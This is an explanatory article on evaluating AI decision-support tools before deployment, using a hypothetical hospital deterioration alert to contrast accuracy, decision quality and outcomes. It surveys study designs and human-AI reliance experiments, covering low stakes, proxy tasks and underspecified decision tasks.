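# Evaluating AI decision support before deployment: retrospective studies and prospective simulation

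## What does it mean to evaluate decision support before it is used?

AI decision support is software that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. For example, hospital software alerts a nurse that a patient is getting worse, a risk score estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a screening tool suggests which reports about a child's safety a caseworker should look into first. Such tools are already common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of people in the United States live in places that use risk scores to inform release decisions before trial.

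A hospital or court considering a decision support tool has to estimate its effect before anyone relies on it. It can look at past cases, run experiments with no real stakes, or test the tool in a simulation of the work. Liu and colleagues point out that it often cannot rely on the vendor's own figures, because the vendor usually developed the model for a different population, task or setting. Saying that a tool "works" can also mean several things, which need different kinds of study.

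### A hospital alert

A hypothetical example makes these meanings easier to tell apart. Of the 1,000 patients on a hospital's general wards, 50 will deteriorate, meaning they will get so much worse that death or serious harm becomes much more likely. The hospital is considering an alert that uses vital signs and laboratory results to warn the nurse. The alert catches 40 of the 50 but also fires falsely for 95 of the other 950, so 40 of its 135 alerts, or about 30%, are correct.

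The 40 out of 50 is the alert's sensitivity (80%), the 855 out of 950 for whom it correctly does not fire is its specificity (90%), and the 40 out of 135 is its positive predictive value (30%). Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 patients whom the alert classifies correctly, is 89.5%. An alert that never fired would be more accurate, at 95%.

Predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, give the example of a heart test used on 1,000 people. Its sensitivity is 80%, the same as on the invented ward, and its specificity is slightly worse, at 87.5%. About 62% of its positive results are right, twice the share on the ward, because 200 of the 1,000 people are ill rather than 50.

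The invented rate of deterioration is realistic, but the invented alert gives fewer false alarms than the models in one published review. Deterioration occurs in up to 5% of hospital patients, according to Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. Their own machine-learning score, eCARTv5, had a sensitivity of 52% and a positive predictive value of 9% at its moderate-risk threshold. These figures count every score, and a typical patient has dozens, so they do not compare directly with figures per patient. The invented alert fires 3.4 times for each true case. A review by Linnen and colleagues, which *MultiCardioNet* summarises, found 4.9 alerts per true case for statistical models and 7.1 for simple point scores.

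### Accuracy, decisions and outcomes

All these figures describe the model's accuracy, which is how well its output matches what happens to patients. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, distinguish two aspects of accuracy, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores rank people who fall ill above people who do not. Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual rates of illness, for example whether about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. Papers often report discrimination as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

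Decision quality is about whether the nurses call a doctor for the patients who need one. To measure it, someone has to specify which action the alert should change. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that "predicts deterioration" is not enough and that a useful tool has a linked action, such as a bedside check or a transfer.

Evaluators also have to choose a standard for a good decision. A nurse who does not call a doctor for a patient with a 2% risk has probably decided well, even if that patient collapses an hour later. Liu and colleagues warn against scoring people by outcomes, because such a score ignores what they could have known at the time.

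Outcomes are what then happens to the patients. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) order them from proximal to distal in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*. The time between an alert and the response to it is proximal and fairly easy to trace to the tool. Deaths are distal and matter more, but so many other things affect them that an evaluator needs a much stronger study to attribute a change to the tool.

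Accuracy can improve without changing outcomes. Suppose that without the alert, the nurses would call a doctor early for 30 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, and that the alert overlaps with their judgement as follows.

| Of the 50 patients who deteriorate | Alert fires | Alert does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses would call early anyway | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Nurses would not call early | 15 | 5 | 20 |
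| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The alert can help only the 15 patients for whom it fires and the nurses would not otherwise have called a doctor. Suppose the nurses act on it for six of the 15, and two of those six survive who would otherwise have died. The vendor then releases a new model that catches 45 of the 50 with no more false alarms, which raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%. But if the five additional patients it catches are the five whom the nurses would have noticed anyway, nobody sees a doctor any sooner and the number of deaths stays the same.

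Something like this seems to have happened in Wisconsin, where schools have a Dropout Early Warning System that predicts which students are at risk of leaving. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Liu and colleagues interpret the results as showing weak or null effects on student success, and cite the study to support the view that predictive accuracy alone rarely achieves a deployment's purpose. Information about a student's school and district was as useful for targeting help as the individual risk scores were. Perdomo and colleagues doubt that individual predictions add much where high inequality drives the outcome.

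The pattern also appears in primary care. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies of AI tools in use with real patients. Some reported better detection or processes of care. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter to patients, and neither showed a benefit. However, ten studies on ten different problems are limited evidence for any general conclusion.

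Part of the explanation may be that designers often concentrate on predicting outcomes and do not model how a recommendation affects the person who receives it, a tendency McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Conversely, Liu and colleagues note that even a weak predictor could in principle improve outcomes if its introduction brought more oversight or more consistent practice.

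### The effect of a tool

What the hospital wants to know is the average outcome when its staff decide with the tool, minus the average outcome when the same staff decide without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, supply a convenient notation. Let Z be 1 if the nurse sees the alert and 0 if she works without it. Let D(Z) be the decision she then makes, with 1 for calling a doctor early and 0 for not calling. Let Y be the outcome that follows from the decision, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. Then:

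effect = average of Y(D(1)) − average of Y(D(0))

On the invented ward, two in every 1,000 patients survive who would otherwise have died, so the effect is −0.002. A negative effect is an improvement because Y counts deaths.

If a nurse had the alert, researchers cannot observe what would have happened to the same patient without it, and vice versa. This unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual outcome. Researchers therefore compare groups, preferably ones formed at random.

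If the alert affects patients only through the nurse's decision, a line of algebra turns the effect into a product:

effect = average of [D(1) − D(0)] × [Y(call) − Y(no call)]

Here D(1) − D(0) is how the alert changes the decision, and Y(call) − Y(no call) is how an early call changes the patient's outcome. A patient contributes nothing if either difference is zero. Accuracy does not appear in the formula, so it matters only to the extent that it leads the alert to change decisions for patients whom a call would help.

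In a hospital pilot, a model that predicted death after surgery had a high AUROC, but clinicians seldom acted on its warnings, and there was often no clear action that would change the outcome for a high-risk patient. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* therefore does not claim that the model had demonstrated clinical value.

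Decisions can also change without getting better. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to demand cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature. For a random subset of hearings, the judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation. In interim data, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the judge's error rate (demanding cash from someone who would have caused no trouble, or releasing someone who then did) did not significantly improve. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) cites a study in which doctors choosing antidepressants did no better with machine-learning recommendations than a control group did without them.

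A live trial can estimate the effect directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 15,965 patients in which doctors received a warning if an AI reading of the patient's electrocardiogram indicated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without, so the estimated effect was seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

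Some comparisons resemble this one but measure something else. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 hospital patients for whom an alert fired. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of these patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. Since every patient had an alert, Z was 1 throughout, and the study compares patients on whom staff acted with patients on whom they did not. Staff chose which patients to act on. The analysis adjusted for recorded differences between the groups but could not adjust for anything a nurse noticed and did not write down.

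"Without the tool" also needs a careful definition, because a hospital that does not adopt the alert still has its nurses' judgement and perhaps an older point score. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the manual rules that an organisation would follow if it had no predictive model, and the fair comparison is with those rules. The formula also treats each patient separately. On a real ward, 95 false alarms take doctors away from other patients, so the alert could harm a patient for whom it never fired. Statisticians call this interference, and the standard methods assume there is none.

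### Five designs

Most studies of an AI decision support tool can be classified by whether the cases were recorded before the researchers planned the study and whether the decisions people make with the tool affect anyone.

| Design | Cases | Do decisions made with the tool affect anyone? | What the hospital could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set evaluation | Recorded before the study | No | Accuracy on past patients |
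| Vignette experiment | Written for the study or adapted from old records | No | Nurses' decisions on paper, with and without the alert |
| Prospective simulation | Constructed for the study | No | Nurses' decisions under staged working conditions |
| Silent trial | Real patients who arrive after the plan is fixed | No, because staff do not see the output | Accuracy on current patients, and what nurses do unaided |
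| Live trial | Real patients who arrive after the plan is fixed | Yes | Decisions and outcomes |

A test-set evaluation runs the model on old records, which would show the hospital that the alert catches 40 of 50 patients. No nurse in those records saw the alert, so D(1) is missing. The records also contain outcomes only for the decisions staff actually made, which creates the selective labels problem.

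In a vignette experiment, people make decisions about written or filmed cases. The internal medicine review includes one in which 50 doctors worked through standard diagnostic cases, some using a large language model and some not. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without. A vignette experiment is the simplest kind of prospective simulation if the researchers construct the cases and fix the plan in advance. Other kinds reproduce more of the job. For example, the hospital could have nurses run a mock ward for a whole shift, with several patients to watch and frequent phone calls. In an in silico simulation, a computer model also replaces the nurses.

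In a silent trial, the hospital would run the alert on its next 1,000 patients and hide the output. The nurses would work as usual, so the trial would give a new count of hits and false alarms and show which patients the nurses call about without the alert. The hospital could then calculate that at most 15 patients could benefit from the alert. How many of the 15 would benefit depends on what nurses do when they see the alert, which can be measured only in a study that shows it to them.

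Planners of a live trial can choose to measure every step from alert to outcome. The protocol for one such trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, includes recording both what staff do after an alert, such as calling in a critical care team, and the number of cardiac arrests.

The table leaves out studies of recorded cases in which decisions made with the tool affected people. Liu and colleagues describe one such study, Albright's analysis of Kentucky court records from before and after a 2011 law that required judges to consider a risk score. These studies are possible only after a tool has been put into use, so a hospital considering a new alert cannot start with one.

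The terms "prospective" and "simulated" are easily confused, but they describe different features of a study. A study is prospective if the researchers fixed the cases, measures and analysis before they collected the data. It is simulated if constructed cases replace real ones, or if a computer model replaces the people who make the decisions. A silent trial is prospective but not simulated, because its patients and nurses are real. A study that replayed last year's admissions with a computer model in place of the nurses would be a retrospective simulation.

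Calling a study retrospective or prospective does not specify whether it measured accuracy, decisions or outcomes. Churpek and colleagues tested the eCARTv5 score on 1.77 million past admissions, where its AUROC was 0.834, and then on 205,946 new ones with data arriving in real time, where it was 0.828. This is good evidence that the score remains about as accurate on a hospital's live data as on stored data, but both figures measure only accuracy. In Swedish primary care, a skin-lesion app that Jain and colleagues include in their review reached an AUROC of 0.960 for melanoma in a prospective study with real patients. Every lesion still went through the standard work-up, so the study could not isolate any effect of the app on how doctors managed their patients.

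## How are human-AI decision experiments designed, and why are the stakes usually low?

Vignette experiments are the cheapest way to find out how a tool changes people's decisions, and researchers have run hundreds of them. Haduong and Smith (2024) used a fairly typical design in *Raising the Stakes*. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for pay, and asked each of them whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. For each review, the worker gave an answer, saw a computer model's prediction, and then kept or changed the answer. The session took about half an hour and paid $10, and wrong answers harmed nobody.

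### The parts of an experiment

The task usually comes from a dataset with known answers. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, diagnosed diseases, assessed loans, forecast students' grades, ranked songs by popularity or chose medicines for imaginary aliens. In some tasks, such as recognising an object in a photograph, the correct answer comes from human judgement. In others, such as predicting a rearrest, it depends on events that the participant cannot observe, and people often do little better than guessing. On a question with two possible answers, Haduong and Smith's participants were correct about 48% of the time, even after seeing the AI's advice.

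Participants may be professionals, students or crowdworkers (people recruited through sites like Mechanical Turk). Most studies of reliance (when people follow AI advice and whether they should) use crowdworkers or other laypeople. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty used laypeople or crowdworkers, and the average study had about 309 participants.

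The AI may be a working model or a script. Researchers call a study with a scripted AI a "Wizard of Oz" study, because a person behind the scenes writes the output that participants attribute to a machine. Seven of the 22 papers simulated the AI. A script lets researchers decide exactly when and how the advice will be wrong. Researchers with a real model can get similar control by selecting cases. Haduong and Smith's model was right on 86% of its test data, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

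Experiments can show the AI's advice alongside the case or after the participant has given a first answer. Twenty of the 22 papers used the second, two-step design, and four showed the advice with the case (some did both). With two steps, researchers can see which answers the advice changed. However, making people commit to an answer first also changes how they think. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide for themselves before seeing a recommendation. A nurse who sees an alert before she has looked at the patient may therefore perform worse than a two-step experiment would suggest.

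The researcher then chooses what to compare. A full design has three arms: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. The hospital from the previous section mainly needs to compare the nurse's decisions with and without the alert. The AI-alone arm shows whether involving the nurse improves on the software's own decisions, which matters if the hospital could automate the decision.

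Finally, the researcher decides how to pay participants. Some studies pay a flat fee, and others add a bonus for correct answers.

### Measuring reliance

Accuracy is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but it does not show whether people followed the right advice. Suppose a nurse works through 100 written cases, each with two possible answers, and gives a first answer before she sees the AI's.

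| Nurse's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 |

The nurse alone gets 70 cases right, the AI alone gets 80, and the two together get 79. Her final answer matches the AI's advice in 85 cases (the agreement fraction), and she changes her answer in 15 (the switch fraction). Neither figure shows whether she was right to agree or to switch.

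The AI was wrong in 20 cases, and the participant's final answer was wrong in 13 of those, so her over-reliance by the usual measure is 65%. But she had already made the same mistake on her own in ten of the 13, so the advice misled her in only three. By the same measure, her under-reliance is 10%, because she ultimately rejected the AI's advice in eight of the 80 cases where it was correct.

To distinguish the AI's influence from coincidental agreement, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that count only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. Ten of the 22 papers use this approach. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the correct advice, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer,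 out of those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is seven out of ten, or 70%. Both measures require a first answer, given before the person sees the advice, which is one reason the two-step design has become standard.

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI or how useful they find it. Raees and Papangelis argue that these ratings do not show whether people rely on the AI appropriately, since someone can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

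### What the experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and error, the researchers converted each difference into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

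People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over the person alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both "synergy", so on average they found augmentation but not synergy. The invented nurse shows the same pattern, with 79 right answers using AI, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the AI alone. Synergy is hard to show, partly because chance error in the scores tends to make the higher of the two baseline scores slightly too high.

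Results depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
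|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the advice, but the pooled data show only that the two patterns occur together.

The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most decision support, the human-AI combination performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimated effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

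A newer analysis covers generative AI, which the 2024 analysis mostly did not. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built AI agents that search for papers, screen them, extract the numbers and update the result as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

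The agreement between the reviews is reassuring, but the second result is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI alone. The automation is another weakness. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second AI model check more, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes. The review also excludes work that has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers found some signs that small studies may inflate the benefit.

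Averages like these are weak evidence about any particular tool, because in both reviews over 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also warned in 2024 that the tasks, procedures and participants researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

### Whose stakes?

An experiment can study a high-stakes domain even when its participants have little at stake. Bail is a high-stakes domain because a wrong decision can jail someone needlessly or put others in danger. But a crowdworker who predicts from an old record whether a defendant was rearrested can lose at most a small bonus.

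Many experiments combine a high-stakes domain with low stakes for the participant. Most of the studies that Lai and colleagues surveyed concerned areas such as justice, medicine, finance and education, but the participants were rarely experts. Five years later, Raees and Papangelis found a similar problem in research on reliance, where about 45% of the 22 papers they reviewed used tasks not relevant to the participants' expertise. About half of the papers acknowledged this kind of limitation.

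The first practical reason for these choices is ethical. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to show people wrong advice, preferably a lot of it. Haduong and Smith could make half of the advice wrong because nothing depended on the answers. Planting errors in the care of real patients would endanger the patients, and an ethics board would be very unlikely to approve it.

Researchers also need to know the correct answer for every case, which pushes them towards existing datasets. Lai and colleagues attribute the popularity of rearrest prediction partly to COMPAS, a widely available dataset on US defendants. They found little research on hiring, despite public concern about AI there, and blame a lack of data. Even court records can't show whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed a court date.

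Sample size is a further constraint. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² ≈ 15.7 / g²

if the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of g at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 0.5, close to the average benefit of having AI at all, takes about 63 people per group. A difference of 0.2, which would be plausible for two ways of displaying the same advice, takes about 390. Giving each person many cases reduces these numbers somewhat.

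Cost and recruitment help explain why researchers turn to crowdworkers. At Haduong and Smith's rate of $20 an hour, half-hour sessions for two groups of 390 people would cost about $7,800. At an assumed $200 an hour for doctors, the same experiment would cost $78,000, and the researcher would have to recruit 780 doctors.

Haduong and Smith are unusually open about choosing their task for such reasons. They write that detecting fake reviews has some importance but carries little inherent risk, needs no expertise and has little bearing on the workers' own lives. They wanted a task with almost no pressure of its own so that they could add pressure and measure its effect.

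### What low stakes do to the results

Using laypeople in place of experts should make AI look more helpful. A crowdworker reads X-rays less accurately than a radiologist and so has more to gain from good advice, but is less able to recognise bad advice. The pooled data in the 2024 review partly support this reasoning, since people gained more from AI when it outperformed them.

But comparisons between types of participant do not show the expected pattern. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between the types, and *AutoAnalysis*, also by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other people did. Inattention might explain this. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions because workers failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to answer open questions. However, crowdworkers and professionals also do different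 tasks in these studies, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

Low stakes could also matter because people try less hard. To test this, Haduong and Smith told 40 participants that their pay was fixed. They told another 45 that they could earn a bonus on top of the $5 base pay but would lose part of the bonus for each mistake. They framed the bonus as money to lose because people tend to work harder to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount.

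The second group saw the reviews in two sets of eight. In the high-stakes set, the bonus was $2 and each mistake cost 80 cents, so three mistakes eliminated it. In the low-stakes set, the bonus was $1 and each mistake cost 10 cents, so a worker who got all eight wrong would still keep 20 cents.

In the high-stakes set, participants switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay (p = 0.008), and they kept correct first answers about as often when the advice was wrong. In the low-stakes set, they gave up correct answers for wrong advice more often than the fixed-pay group (p = 0.013). Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure leads people to use advice more appropriately when the stakes are high.

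The effects were tiny, though. The difference in switching to correct advice had a rank-biserial correlation of 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that a randomly drawn high-stakes score is higher than a fixed-pay score only 2.3 percentage points more often than it is lower. Overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, not a significant difference. In a second experiment with 76 people, highlighted words explained the AI's prediction. The high-stakes advantage was no longer significant, and participants again abandoned correct answers more often in the low-stakes set.

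Two dollars slightly changed how people used advice but did not make them more accurate. This is weak evidence about the pressure on a judge or a nurse. The largest possible loss was small, and the threatened losses seem never to have been imposed, because the researchers had promised a minimum wage and gave everyone a flat $5 bonus at the end. A bonus also cannot reproduce the pressure of responsibility. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz in which that pressure led to less appropriate reliance on AI, the opposite direction from the experiment's result.

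### Asking people the wrong question

Researchers sometimes simplify the task so much that participants no longer make the decision. In these proxy tasks, participants instead predict the AI's output, on the theory that someone who understands the AI will use it well. Buçinca and colleagues tested this theory with two online experiments about the fat content of meals.

In the proxy experiment, 183 crowdworkers looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. They saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation from the AI, then predicted whether the AI would classify the plate as above a given percentage of fat. In the decision experiment, 102 other crowdworkers looked at the same plates and decided for themselves whether the fat content was above the threshold. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only a recommendation, and 65 saw a recommendation with an explanation. The AI was a script that was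 right 75% of the time.

Everyone who received explanations saw both four photographs of plates that the AI had identified as similar and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Decisions that were right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
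| Decisions that were right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decision preferred the similar plates, while people who had to make the decision themselves preferred the ingredients. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups and got the same main results.

They suggest that a proxy task makes people study the AI, whereas people making a decision focus mainly on the decision and look at the AI only as much as they choose to. In a smaller study that supports this, 11 people made the same decisions while explaining their thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the proxy experiment had. Talking about the explanations apparently made them more attentive.

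The last row of the table matters most for safety. People were better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates, although those making the decision trusted the ingredients more. A designer who followed the preferences of people doing the real task would have chosen the ingredients, which led to more over-reliance. The proxy experiment happened to favour the safer explanation, but only in participants' ratings. They predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation (64%).

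The decision experiment also shows how much a comparison arm adds. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with a recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well. If the hospital looked only at these totals, it would conclude that explanations help and miss how the two forms differ when the AI is wrong. In this "actual" task, paid participants judged photographs of food for ten minutes, so it is realistic only compared with the proxy.

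### When can a study call a decision flawed?

Researchers often conclude from human-AI decision experiments that people rely on AI too much or too little. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that most of these experiments can't justify that conclusion. Like Liu and colleagues, they judge a decision by what the person could have known, so an experiment must give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

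Participants need to know what might be true, what they can choose and how the researcher will score each choice. They also need to be told how likely each possibility is, or be able to work it out from how common it is in general and how reliable the advice is.

One of Hullman and colleagues' examples is a person deciding whether to book a flight that might be delayed. The person gains 0.5 for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses 1 for booking one that is delayed. Not booking loses 0.5 if the flight would have been on time and gains 0.8 if it would have been delayed. If q is the probability of a delay, the expected scores are:

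booking: 0.5 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 0.5 − 1.5q

not booking: −0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = −0.5 + 1.3q

Booking is better when q is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. So at a 40% risk of delay the best choice is not to book, even though the flight will probably leave on time. A participant who did not know the scoring rule might reasonably treat both mistakes as equally bad and book, which the researcher would record as an error.

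The same problem arises when participants aren't told how common delays are. Suppose they know that the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and the AI predicts that a particular flight will be delayed. If half of all flights are delayed, the prediction is right 80% of the time, and the participant should not book. If only 10% are delayed, it is right about 31% of the time, and the participant should book. Without the overall delay rate, nobody can tell whether following the advice is over-reliance or good judgment.

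Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 of the studies in Lai and colleagues' survey. Seven concerned perceptions or matters of taste, where the standard does not apply. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of these gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Twenty-five did not give enough information in any condition, and four did not report enough detail to tell.

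Only seven of the 39 studies rewarded participants by the same rule used to score their answers, and 14 paid a flat fee, which gives people no reason to prefer one kind of mistake to another. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so practice may have improved since.

*Raising the Stakes* is newer and has the same weakness. Haduong and Smith did not tell participants how accurate the model was and gave no feedback on their answers. A worker who guessed that the model was about as accurate as it had been on the test data (86%) would have had good reason to follow nearly all of its advice. But the researchers had selected reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. This worker would have scored badly on self-reliance, more because of the choice of reviews than because of any flaw in reasoning.

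One objection is that this standard is too strict because people bring their own knowledge to a task. Travellers know something about delays, and nurses know roughly how often their patients deteriorate. Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers who rely on such knowledge are also testing whether participants' beliefs happen to match the dataset. This can penalise experts in particular. If 5% of a nurse's patients deteriorate but half of those in the experiment do, her experience will make her too sceptical of the alerts. Researchers can avoid this by telling her the rate in the experiment or asking for her own estimate before she sees the advice.

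When a study meets the standard, researchers can trace a poor decision to a particular step. The person may have started with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, given the new information too much or too little weight, or chosen badly despite a correct estimate of the risk. Each error calls for a different remedy. For example, a clearer display helps someone who misread the information but not someone who gave it the wrong weight.

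An experiment can meet the standard and still be unrealistic. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, people look at election forecasts and say whether they would vote, and the researcher wants to know which display leads to better decisions. Voting in the experiment is free and changes nothing, so no answer is better than another. If the researcher charged participants 25 cents to vote and told them their vote would not affect the simulated result, the correct answer would be never to vote. But the problem would then have little to do with why people vote in real elections, such as wanting to be a good citizen.

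An experiment that falls short of the standard can still be useful. If the researcher randomly assigns people to decide with or without AI and those with AI are more accurate, Hullman and colleagues accept that the AI caused the difference. The researcher cannot also conclude that the people without AI decided badly. But for a hospital choosing whether to buy an alert, the comparison matters more than whether its nurses reason perfectly.

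### Do simple tasks isolate mechanisms?

One defense of simple, low-stakes tasks is that they are meant to isolate the effect of a single feature of AI advice, not to be realistic. An experiment on hotel reviews can hold everything else constant, as a biologist does by studying cells in a dish. Lai and colleagues grant that artificial tasks let researchers control for confounding factors, although the results may not carry over to real applications.

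*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used this control in an experiment. Participants received advice from AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by an area under the curve like the AUROC for risk scores. When confidence was more informative, the person and the AI together did better relative to whichever of them was more accurate alone. An increase of 0.1 in the area under the curve went with a gain of about two percentage points. A hospital could hardly run this test on a live alert, because a new version of the alert would probably change both accuracy and confidence.

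This is strong evidence that informative confidence can help people use advice. Whether it would help nurses on a ward depends on whether the mechanism works the same way there, and effects in this field often change with the task. In the hotel and bird experiment, the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people using it did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on the other. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, people's preferences reversed when the question changed, even though the plates and the types of explanation stayed the same.

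Findings on explanations vary in the same way, on a larger scale. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers newer systems and mostly different studies, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. Explanations did not make Haduong and Smith's participants more accurate. Raees and Papangelis looked at attempts to improve how people rely on AI, such as adding explanations or making people think before they see the advice. They classed the results as positive in seven papers, negative in five and without a clear effect in six.

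One well-controlled experiment can establish that something is possible, for instance that a list of the ingredients an AI recognised makes people miss more of its mistakes. A hospital can use this to decide what to look for when an alert lists its reasons. But to predict how often its own nurses would fail to recognise a false alarm, the hospital needs evidence that the effect holds across several tasks, including some that resemble ward work, and among people who do the job. Few of these experiments recruit such people, so that evidence has to come mainly from simulations with professionals and from studies of the tool in use.

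## What can past data show about a tool nobody has used yet?

Before any nurse sees the alert, the hospital can run it on the records of past patients. Most studies of medical AI work this way. Niemiec (2022), in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, reports that researchers often criticize the evidence for its shortage of prospective studies in real clinics.

Old records are a good place to start because the hospital already has them, a computer can score a year of admissions in hours, and the sample can be much larger than a trial could recruit. Errors the software makes on old records also harm nobody, which is why European guidance that Niemiec quotes accepts retrospective analysis in some situations. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) adds that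 a randomised trial of every new idea would be very slow and costly, and that putting an untested model into a live record system could endanger patients and erode staff's trust.

### What the records can establish

Old records are well suited to measuring accuracy. The hospital can use them to check both discrimination and calibration, because neither depends on how nurses would react to the alert.

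Large samples also let the hospital check accuracy in small groups of patients. If a tenth of the 1,000 patients on the invented ward are over 85, only about five of them will deteriorate, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 80%. A sample of 100,000 past admissions would include about 500 patients over 85 who deteriorated, and the margin of error around a sensitivity of 80% would be about 3.5 percentage points.

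Records also show whether a model works outside the places where its developer trained it. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, took data from three health care organisations to build a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital was not one of them, so its records could provide an independent test.

However, D(1), the nurse's decision with the alert, is missing from old records, and researchers who want to estimate it have to make assumptions.

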